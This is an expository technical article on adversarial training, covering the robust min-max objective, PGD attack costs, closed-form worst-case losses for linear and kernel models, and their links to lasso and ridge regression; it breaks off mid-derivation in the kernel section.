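# Training robust models without solving the inner maximisation, and the generalisation bounds that result

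## What is the inner maximisation, and why avoid it?

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not change its output. It is meant to counter adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unaltered to a person but that a trained network gets wrong. An attacker who knows the network can usually make one by slightly changing an image's pixel values in the direction that raises the network's loss, the number that training tries to lower. Before each update of the model's parameters, adversarial training runs this attack on every image in the batch, looking for the small change that raises the loss most. It then updates the parameters on the altered images.

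That search is the inner maximisation. It multiplies the computation needed for training, and for neural networks it is only approximate. For both reasons, researchers have looked for ways to train robust models without it, and have asked what they can prove about how those models perform on new data.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form that most later work has kept:

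$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

CIFAR-10, the usual test bed, is a collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, each belonging to one of ten classes. Here $x$ is one photograph, written as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (three colour values per pixel), and $y$ is its correct label, say "frog". The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of these labelled photographs. The parameters $\theta$ are the network's weights, and $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to "frog". The perturbation $\delta$ is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to the photograph, and the budget $\varepsilon$ limits its size. For fixed weights, the maximum inside the brackets is the worst loss that any allowed perturbation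 of this photograph can cause. The minimum outside is taken over the weights, to make this worst loss as low as possible on average.

The quantity under the outer minimum is the robust risk, $R_\varepsilon(\theta)$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole distribution. What training lowers is the average over the $n$ photographs at hand, the empirical robust risk:

$$\hat R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

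The difference $R_\varepsilon(\theta)-\hat R_\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the robust generalisation gap. If it is large, the model resists attacks on its training images but fails under the same attacks on new images. Because of this gap, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, kept the weights that did best under attack on held-out images rather than the final weights.

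### Measuring the perturbation

Whether a perturbation $\delta$ counts as small depends on the attack norm. The ℓ1 norm of $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value. All belong to the ℓp family, where $p$ is the exponent. The most common setting on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale.

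A budget of the same numerical size allows very different perturbations under different norms. A perturbation of the full 8/255 in all 3,072 coordinates has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same photographs. An ℓ1 budget differs again, because the attacker can use all of it on one pixel.

The dual norm translates a budget into damage. For a vector $w$ it is the largest inner product that $w$ has with any vector of unit attack norm:

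$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general, the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_{p^*}$, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$. If a model scores an image by the linear formula $w\cdot x$, a perturbation within budget can change the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and some perturbation achieves this maximum.

Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.01. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can move the score by 0.96, because the ℓ1 norm adds up every weight. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.28, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.5 allows only 0.005. Many tiny weights therefore make a model much more vulnerable to an attacker who can change every pixel than to one who can change only a few.

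For nonlinear functions, the Lipschitz constant plays a similar role. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, for stated norms on each side. If the loss, as a function of the image, has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ with respect to the attack norm, no perturbation within budget can raise it by more than $\Lambda\varepsilon$. For the linear score above, the constant is $\|w\|_*$. For a deep network, it is hard to compute. The product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices is an upper bound, but Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, point out that it is loose because the most strongly amplified directions of successive layers would have to line up for it to be tight, and generically they don't.

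### One step of the search, and the bill

The standard way of searching for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly misleading, since the attack climbs the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts from a random perturbation within the budget. The program runs the perturbed frog image through the network and computes the loss. It then backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 input values, holding the weights fixed. It keeps only the sign of each entry, because under an ℓ∞ limit the steepest climb moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down. It multiplies the signs by a step size $\alpha$ and adds the result to the current perturbation. Finally, it projects the perturbation back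 into the budget by clipping each entry to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.

For example, one colour value of the frog might be 120 out of 255, with a current perturbation of +7. Gowal and colleagues used a step size of 2/255, so if the gradient there is positive, the step raises the perturbation to +9. The projection cuts it back to +8, and the network receives 128. They ran ten such steps per update, slightly more than enough to move any coordinate from one end of its allowed range to the other.

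After the last step, the program holds $\delta$ constant and computes one more gradient, with respect to the weights, to update the model. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass, while an adversarial update with $K$ attack steps needs $K+1$ of each, so ten-step training takes about eleven times as much computation. The basic setup of Gowal and colleagues runs for 78,000 updates with batches of 128 images. Its attack steps add 780,000 batch gradients, which are used to update $\delta$ rather than the weights.

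Reducing $K$ saves computation, but Gowal and colleagues report that using fewer than seven steps often produces a network with obfuscated gradients (gradients that no longer lead an attack to the damaging perturbations) unless the trainer takes special care. They found no significant improvement from using more than ten. One-step attacks need much less computation, but *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes runs in which training with them left networks with zero robust accuracy. Other methods carry perturbations over from one batch to the next, or share a backward pass between the attack and the weight update. These methods, which Johnson and Rim class as ways of reusing computation, reduce the computation the search needs but still carry it out.

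### Why the search is not exact

Gradient ascent with carefully chosen steps can reach the maximum of a concave function from any starting point, but a neural network's loss is not a concave function of the perturbation. In a network built from ReLU units, each unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network acts as one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). The cross-entropy loss is then a convex function of the input, so its highest value within that region is at the edge. Beyond the edge, some unit switches and a different affine map applies, which changes the shape of the loss. With $N$ units there are up to $2^N$ on-off patterns, though not all of them can occur near a given image.

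Finding the best perturbation exactly means, in effect, working out which of these patterns allows the highest loss. Gowal and colleagues state that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it does not rule out exact answers for small or convenient networks.

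Mądry and colleagues argued that none of this matters much in practice. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find points with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

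The experiment is good evidence about what PGD finds but weaker evidence about what it misses, since each of those runs used gradient ascent and would tend to miss the same narrow peaks. The paper concedes that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

What holds without any conjecture is an inequality. For every perturbation $\hat\delta$ within the budget,

$$L(\theta,\,x+\hat\delta,\,y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

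An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. When training minimises this lower bound, the loss can fall because the worst perturbation has become less harmful or because the attack has got worse at finding it, and the training loss alone does not show which.

The second kind of improvement does occur. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones. The network's accuracy was 71.08% against a 20-step PGD attack and 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks. They call this an extreme case. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a milder and more typical one. Its baseline network, trained with plain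 ten-step PGD adversarial training, scored 49.12% against 20 steps of PGD, 47.51% against 100 steps, and 44.28% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The weights were the same throughout, so nearly five points of the apparent robustness came from the weakness of the 20-step attack.

A component of the model can also block the gradients outright. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, describes a defence that picks a class partway through with a hard "take the largest" operation. The operation's output changes in jumps, so gradient attacks have no slope to follow, and a naive test makes the defence look much safer than it is. Wang built a separate attack with smoother stand-in models to test the defence fairly.

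Even AutoAttack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, also lists each entry's lowest accuracy under any known attack. One network has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when testers add perturbations computed on the older model it was built from.

### The standard to meet

The highest reported robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is around 75%. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. They evaluated the model themselves, and the result is not on the RobustBench list. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 robust models that RobustBench lists for this setting, which have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a highest AutoAttack figure of 75.28%.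 However, RobustBench also records a stronger attack that reduces the top model's accuracy to 73.10%. That is lower than the 73.71% that a network from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, maintains against all attacks tried on it so far. The leaderboard's entry for the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues is 44.04%.

These leading models all use the inner search. Wu and colleagues used ten attack steps per update in a variant called TRADES, which searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities and adds that change to the ordinary loss. Much of the progress since 2017 came from larger networks and from millions of extra training images made by diffusion models (image generators), and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still treats adversarial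 training on such images as the state of the art. An alternative that drops the search is therefore competing with a method that has been scaled up with a great deal of computation, and a comparison with a small PGD-trained baseline is weak evidence of whether it could replace that method.

More computation alone looks unlikely to bring networks up to human accuracy, however. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, curves that predict robust accuracy from model size, data and computation. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. Extrapolations that long deserve some suspicion, but the estimate would have to be too high by several orders of magnitude for the goal to be practical. The human volunteers failed on the remaining 10% because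 the perturbation had changed those images enough that the original label no longer fitted, so errors on them don't reflect a flaw in the network.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel puts the average drop at 7.59 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. Removing the search might not recover any of this accuracy, since the drop may come from the robust objective rather than how it is optimised.

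### The ways out

For some models, especially linear classifiers, the inner maximum has an exact formula that training can minimise directly. Another approach moves the perturbation from pixel space to the feature space of a kernel method (one that fits a linear function after mapping the inputs into a much larger space), where the worst case is easier to write down. Distributionally robust methods let the adversary choose a whole distribution of data near the observed one. This usually still requires a search, but the search can be better behaved. Sensitivity penalties replace the attack with a loss term for how steeply the model's output or loss changes around each training point. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the approximation can only overestimate that loss.

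## For which models and losses can the worst case be written down exactly?

The inner maximum has an exact formula when the model's output depends on the input only through one linear score, $w\cdot x$. Linear regression is the simplest case, because its prediction is the score itself. Two-class linear classifiers, such as logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, also qualify because the sign of the score determines the predicted class.

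### From the dual norm to a formula

A perturbation within the budget can shift the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in either direction, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. Every shift in between is also possible, so a search over thousands of pixel values reduces to a search over one number.

If the loss is a convex function of the score, even that search is unnecessary, because a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the two ends. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved the result in this general form:

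$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\max\Big\{\ell\big(w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big),\ \ell\big(w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)\Big\}$$

For the common losses, we know in advance which of the two values is larger, so a program doesn't have to compute both. In classification with labels $y=\pm1$, the margin $m=y(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. The worst perturbation therefore lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. In regression, the loss grows with the absolute residual $r=|y-w\cdot x|$. The worst perturbation moves the prediction further from $y$, which adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to $r$.

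| Loss | Without attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | $\max(0,\,1-m+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*)$ |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $\log(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*})$ |
| Absolute | $r$ | $r+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ |
| Squared | $r^2$ | $(r+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*)^2$ |

The absolute loss is the only one for which the attack adds a separate penalty that is the same for every training point. In the hinge loss, the attack's term is inside the maximum, so a point with a margin above $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ has zero loss.

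For a loss that only ever falls as the margin grows, the argument doesn't need convexity at all, so it also covers the plain count of errors. An attacker can push a correctly classified point onto or over the boundary exactly when its margin is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The robust accuracy of a linear classifier is therefore something one can compute, with none of the doubt that surrounds accuracy under PGD. (For images there is one small catch. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, so if some perturbed pixels would have to leave the range from 0 to 1, it overstates the damage.)

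### A worked example

Take $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,\,0.5)$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$. The score is $2-0.5=1.5$, and since the label is $+1$, the margin is also 1.5.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of $w$ | Shift | Margin | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.96 |
| ℓ2 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.37 |
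| ℓ1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.21 |

To lower the margin, the ℓ∞ attacker adds $(-0.3,\,+0.3)$, changing both coordinates by the full budget. The ℓ2 attacker moves opposite to $w$, adding about $(-0.27,\,+0.13)$. The ℓ1 attacker puts its whole budget on the first coordinate, which has the larger weight, and adds $(-0.3,\,0)$. None of them changes the predicted class, which would take a budget of 0.5 under ℓ∞, 0.67 under ℓ2 and 0.75 under ℓ1.

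Under the squared loss, the same point is a regression problem with target 1. The prediction of 1.5 is too high, so the worst perturbation now raises it. Under ℓ∞ the attacker adds $(+0.3,\,-0.3)$, the prediction becomes 2.4, and the squared error is $1.4^2=1.96$.

In the ℓ∞ case, each coordinate moves by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) shows that FGSM finds the exact worst case for linear classifiers under this norm, so the further steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) can't improve on it.

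### How close is this to lasso and ridge?

Lasso and ridge regression are standard ways of keeping the weights of a linear model small. Lasso minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Ridge adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ instead, which shrinks all the weights. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so one would expect ℓ∞ adversarial training to behave like lasso and ℓ2 adversarial training like ridge.

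The resemblance is close but not exact. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, multiplied out the worst-case squared loss. Averaged over the training points, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i r_i\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

The middle term multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the residuals, and has no counterpart in lasso or ridge. This term is not convex, but the whole expression is, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. For ℓ2 attacks, Khoury shows that any reasonable optimiser finds the same unique minimum for all but one value of ε. He suspects that no formula gives this minimum. The closed form removes the inner search, but the weights must still be found by ordinary minimisation.

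The middle term simplifies when every target is positive, every feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that $\|w\|_*\le y_i/\|x_i\|$ for every point. No prediction can then exceed its target, so each absolute residual equals $y_i-w\cdot x_i$. The predictions average to zero, so the mean of these residuals is the mean target $\bar y$. The middle term becomes $2\varepsilon\bar y\|w\|_*$, and the objective is the mean squared error plus an increasing function of $\|w\|_*$. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a solution of ℓ∞ adversarial training is also a lasso solution for some $\lambda$, though no formula converts ε into that $\lambda$. Similar reasoning links ℓ2 adversarial training with ridge regression. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the match holds approximately without the other conditions.

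Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements per patient to predict the progress of the disease. As they varied ε and $\lambda$, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training followed nearly the same paths as those from lasso. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave weights similar to those from ridge until ε reached about 0.3, where they all dropped to zero together, whereas ridge weights only shrink gradually. The later paper shows that this all-zero model is optimal if and only if ε is at least $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where $X$ is the matrix with the training inputs as rows and $y$ is the vector of targets.

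### Small budgets and more features than data

The methods differ most when there are more features than training points. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, noise included, and the one with the smallest dual norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge and (with some care about ties) lasso approach such a solution only as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Adversarial training reaches it at a positive budget. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, if the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator is optimal if and only if ε is at most

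$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad \hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1}\ \alpha\cdot y$$

They explain the sudden transition with a single training point. Let $x$ have length 1, the target be 1, and the attack norm be ℓ2. The best $w$ points along $x$, so write $w=ax$. The worst-case loss is then $(|1-a|+\varepsilon|a|)^2$. As long as $a$ is between 0 and 1, raising it by 0.01 cuts the residual by 0.01 and adds $0.01\varepsilon$ to the attack term. This lowers the loss if ε is below 1, so the optimum is $a=1$, an exact fit. If ε is above 1, it raises the loss, so the optimum is $a=0$. Ridge on the same point gives $a=1/(1+\lambda)$, which is never exactly 1 for positive $\lambda$. In a simulation with 60 data points and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted $\bar\varepsilon$.

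Reducing the budget below $\bar\varepsilon$ therefore has no effect on the trained model. Ordinary training can also produce the same model as adversarial training. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which is the solution to ℓ2 adversarial training for every budget up to $\bar\varepsilon$.

A linear model whose weights $w$ have a small ℓ2 norm resists ℓ2 attacks, but it may not resist others. If $R$ is its expected squared error on new data and $R_\varepsilon$ is the same error under attack, the closed form implies $\sqrt{R_\varepsilon}-\sqrt R\le\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. For ℓ2 attacks, the norm in this bound is ℓ2, so the bound is small. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is ℓ1, which can be larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

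For Gaussian features and an ℓ2 attack, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, give the robust risk exactly:

$$R_\varepsilon=R+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|w\|_2\sqrt R+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

These are the same three terms as before, with the average residual replaced by its expected value for a Gaussian. They also found that adversarial training lowers the error on unperturbed data when features outnumber data points, and raises it when data are plentiful. That fits the comparison with ridge, since extra shrinkage helps most when a model is too flexible.

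### Setting the budget without knowing the noise

Suppose the targets come from a true linear rule plus noise, $y_i=w_0\cdot x_i+e_i$. The in-sample error is the average squared difference between the fitted and the true function values at the training inputs:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(\hat w\cdot x_i-w_0\cdot x_i\big)^2$$

It measures how well the fit separates signal from noise. It does not measure performance on new inputs or under attack.

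For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that if

$$\varepsilon>3\,\frac{\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{\|e\|_1}$$

then the in-sample error is at most

$$8\varepsilon\|w_0\|_1\Big(\tfrac1n\|e\|_1+10\,\varepsilon\|w_0\|_1\Big)$$

The numerator of the threshold is the largest inner product between any feature and the noise, and the denominator is the total size of the noise. If the noise becomes ten times larger, both grow tenfold and the threshold doesn't change. The corresponding condition for lasso is $\lambda>3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/n$, whose right-hand side does grow tenfold, so choosing $\lambda$ by this rule requires knowing how noisy the data are.

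The middle term of the expanded loss explains the difference. It acts like a lasso penalty with $\lambda$ equal to $2\varepsilon$ times the average residual. Noisier data leave larger residuals, so the penalty adjusts itself. (The square-root lasso, which penalises the root of the mean squared error, has the same property.)

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and feature values no larger than $M$, a budget proportional to $M\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ is enough with high probability. The in-sample error then falls at the rate $M\sigma\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, the same as for lasso with $\lambda$ tuned to the true $\sigma$. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies this by only about 1.4. The match with lasso holds for large samples, because the second part of the bound above doesn't shrink with the noise and can dominate when there are few samples and almost no noise. If at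 most $s$ of the true weights are nonzero and the features are not too strongly correlated, the rate improves to one proportional to $s(\log d)/n$, as Xie and Huo showed in 2024.

The guarantee does not extend to the interpolating solutions described above. An interpolator reproduces the noise, so its in-sample error stays near $\sigma^2$ however much data there is. For large enough $n$, the theorem must therefore require a budget greater than $\bar\varepsilon$.

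Nobody observes $e$, but its scale cancels, so simulated noise can replace it. In 2025 Ribeiro and colleagues proposed drawing many vectors of standard Gaussian noise, computing $\|X^\top e\|_\infty/\|e\|_1$ for each, and using the 95th percentile as the default ε. They leave out the factor of 3 because the smaller value works better in practice, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the default. The rule still assumes something about the shape of the noise, and it chooses ε for good prediction, so the value may have little to do with what a real attacker can do.

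### Solving the problem quickly

Once the inner maximum is removed, a general-purpose convex solver can handle small problems, but it becomes very slow with many features. The usual deep-learning method, which alternates between an attack and a gradient step, also converges slowly because the norm in the formula is not differentiable everywhere. The 2025 paper gives a solver for each of the two main losses.

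For logistic loss it introduces an extra variable $t$ in place of the attack term:

$$\min_{w,\,t}\ \frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i)+t}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

A larger $t$ only raises the loss, so at the optimum $t$ equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and the solution is the same as in the original form. But the loss is now smooth, because the norm, which has kinks, appears only in the constraint. The solver takes a gradient step and then projects $(w,t)$ back onto the constraint, which for ℓ∞ attacks mainly requires sorting the weights. After $k$ steps the guaranteed error is of order $1/k$, or $1/k^2$ with momentum, compared with $1/\sqrt k$ for gradient descent on the original form. Cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of 100 therefore takes 100 times as many steps with this method, 10 times as many with momentum, and 10,000 times as many with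 gradient descent on the original form.

For squared loss the solver uses the identity

$$(a+b)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\Big(\frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta}\Big)$$

which turns the square of a sum into a weighted sum of squares. With the weights held fixed, what remains is a weighted ridge regression, and that has a known solution. The solver alternates between this regression and a simple update of the weights.

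The main test was to predict a measured trait in 504 lines of wheat from their genome sequences. The tailored solver finished in under five minutes, while the general-purpose package CVXPY had not converged after a day. With the default budget, adversarial training explained 35% of the variance in the trait, against 38% for lasso with $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation (repeated fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest). That difference is well within the spread of either result. Ribeiro and colleagues also compared the two methods on seven other regression datasets, with an attack of size 0.2 on the test inputs. Adversarial training did better on all seven, by 0.03 to 0.55 in $R^2$ (the share of variance explained, which is negative when predictions are worse than always predicting the mean).

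### Alternating attack and update can fail

Besides saving time, the formula lets the attack change as the model changes. This matters even for a linear model, whose worst perturbation is easy to compute without the formula. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a linear classifier with hinge loss and a penalty on the squared weights. Training alternates between perturbing all the data in the worst way for the current model and refitting the model to the perturbed data.

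The trouble comes from what Balcan and colleagues call non-robust features, whose class averages the attacker can move to zero or past it. Suppose a feature averages $+0.1$ in the positive class and $-0.1$ in the negative class, and the attacker's budget is 0.3. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack shifts the positive class down to $-0.2$ and the negative class up to $+0.2$. The positive class now has the lower average, so refitting makes the weight negative or zero. If it is negative, the next attack shifts the original averages the other way, to $+0.4$ and $-0.4$, and refitting makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough such features and a strong enough penalty, the process never converges.

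Substituting the formula before minimising avoids this, because the loss then includes the attacker's response to a weight of either sign. Any weight on this feature gains 0.1 per unit of size and loses 0.3, so the best weight is zero. The paper proves that the minimiser puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. In a synthetic experiment with 10,000 training points, the alternating procedure gave perfect accuracy on clean data but zero robust accuracy.

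This failure depends on refitting the model against a frozen attack, so it matters less for ordinary adversarial training. PGD training takes only one small step before attacking again. For a linear model with an exact attack, that step is a (sub)gradient step on the closed-form loss, so training optimises the right objective, at least when the steps are small.

Even so, the kinks can cause smaller problems. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed gradient descent on the exact ℓ∞ logistic loss. If some linear classifier withstands every attack on the training data, then for any constant step size the direction of $w$ converges to the one with the largest robust margin. But no rate holds for all datasets. For any number of steps $T$ above a minimum that depends on the budget, they construct a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above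 a fixed constant, whatever the step size. The loss on this dataset also continues to rise from time to time, however long training runs. This again happens because the weights of features smaller than the budget keep jumping across zero. The construction needs about $16T^4$ of these features, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps, so it doesn't show that typical problems behave this way.

### Where the derivation stops

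Everything above assumes that the attacker can influence only one number. With three or more classes, even a linear model's cross-entropy loss depends on several scores, and the perturbation that most favours "cat" over "frog" is usually not the one that most favours "truck" over "frog". The loss is still convex in the perturbation, so its maximum is at a corner of the allowed region when that region has corners. An ℓ1 ball in $d$ dimensions has $2d$ corners, few enough to check one by one, but an ℓ∞ ball has $2^d$. Counting robust errors remains easy, since one can compare the correct class with each other class separately. The 2025 solvers don't yet cover the multi-class logistic loss.

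If a fixed matrix $S$ is applied to the input first, so that the score is $w\cdot(Sx)$, the formula still holds with $\|S^\top w\|_*$ in place of $\|w\|_*$. The layers of a purely linear network multiply out to a single weight vector, so its worst case is also exact, although training is no longer convex in the separate layers.

With a nonlinearity between the input and the score, the effect of a perturbation depends on where it starts and how far it goes. Replacing $w$ with the gradient of the output at $x$ therefore gives only an estimate. For example, a ReLU unit that computes $\max(0,\,x-0.2)$ has zero gradient at $x=0.1$, so the formula predicts that no attack has any effect. But an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move the input to 0.4, which raises the output from 0 to 0.2. In a deep network, the range of outputs an attacker can reach is still an interval, but finding its ends requires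 solving the original search problem.

The formula holds as long as the model is linear in whatever the attacker perturbs. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it holds for continuous linear functions on any Banach space (a complete normed vector space), including infinite-dimensional ones. It therefore also applies to a nonlinear model when the attacker perturbs the output of the nonlinear step.

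## What changes when the perturbation is applied to kernel features instead of inputs?

Kernel methods are nonlinear models of this kind. A feature map $\phi$ turns each input into a much longer vector, possibly an infinitely long one, and the model is a linear function of that vector. A program never has to build the vector, because training and prediction need only inner products, and the kernel supplies those directly: $k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$. It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if $\gamma$ is larger. The fitted function is a weighted sum of such bumps, one centred on each training point:

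$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)=f\cdot\phi(x)$$

The right-hand side treats $f$ as a weight vector in feature space. The length of this vector is the function's norm, $\|f\|$, and $\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. A function with a small norm can't change much between two inputs with similar features.

An attacker who changes $x$ moves $\phi(x)$ along a curved surface, so the linear formula doesn't apply. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker add a perturbation $h$ to the features themselves:

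$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|h_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-f\cdot(\phi(x_i)+h_i)\big)^2$$

### The inner maximum

The perturbation changes the prediction by $f\cdot h$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is between $-\varepsilon\|f\|$ and $\varepsilon\|f\|$, and the attacker reaches either end by pointing $h$ along $f$ or against it. The worst case then follows as in linear regression, with $\|f\|$ in place of the dual norm of the weights:

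$$\max_{\|h\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-f\cdot(\phi(x)+h)\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2$$

The resulting training objective is convex in $f$. So is the objective for input perturbations, but its inner maximum is generally intractable.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) had already studied attacks on the features in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, where the attacker divides one budget $c$ among all the training points. They showed that if no linear function of the features separates the two classes, the worst total hinge loss is the ordinary total plus $c\|f\|$. With a Gaussian kernel the classes are always separable, so the expression is only an upper bound. Ribeiro and colleagues give every point its own budget, which is closer to ordinary adversarial training.

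### From features back to inputs

A real attacker changes inputs, so the formula is useful for robustness only if it also covers those changes. Take an input perturbation $\delta$ that moves the features by at most $\varepsilon$, meaning $\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|\le\varepsilon$. The difference $\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$ is then one of the perturbations $h$ that the feature attacker could have chosen. The feature attacker can therefore do at least as much damage:

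$$\max_{\delta:\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-f(x+\delta)\big)^2\ \le\ \big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2$$

What remains is to translate the feature budget into an input budget. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|^2=k(x,x)+k(x+\delta,x+\delta)-2k(x,x+\delta)$$

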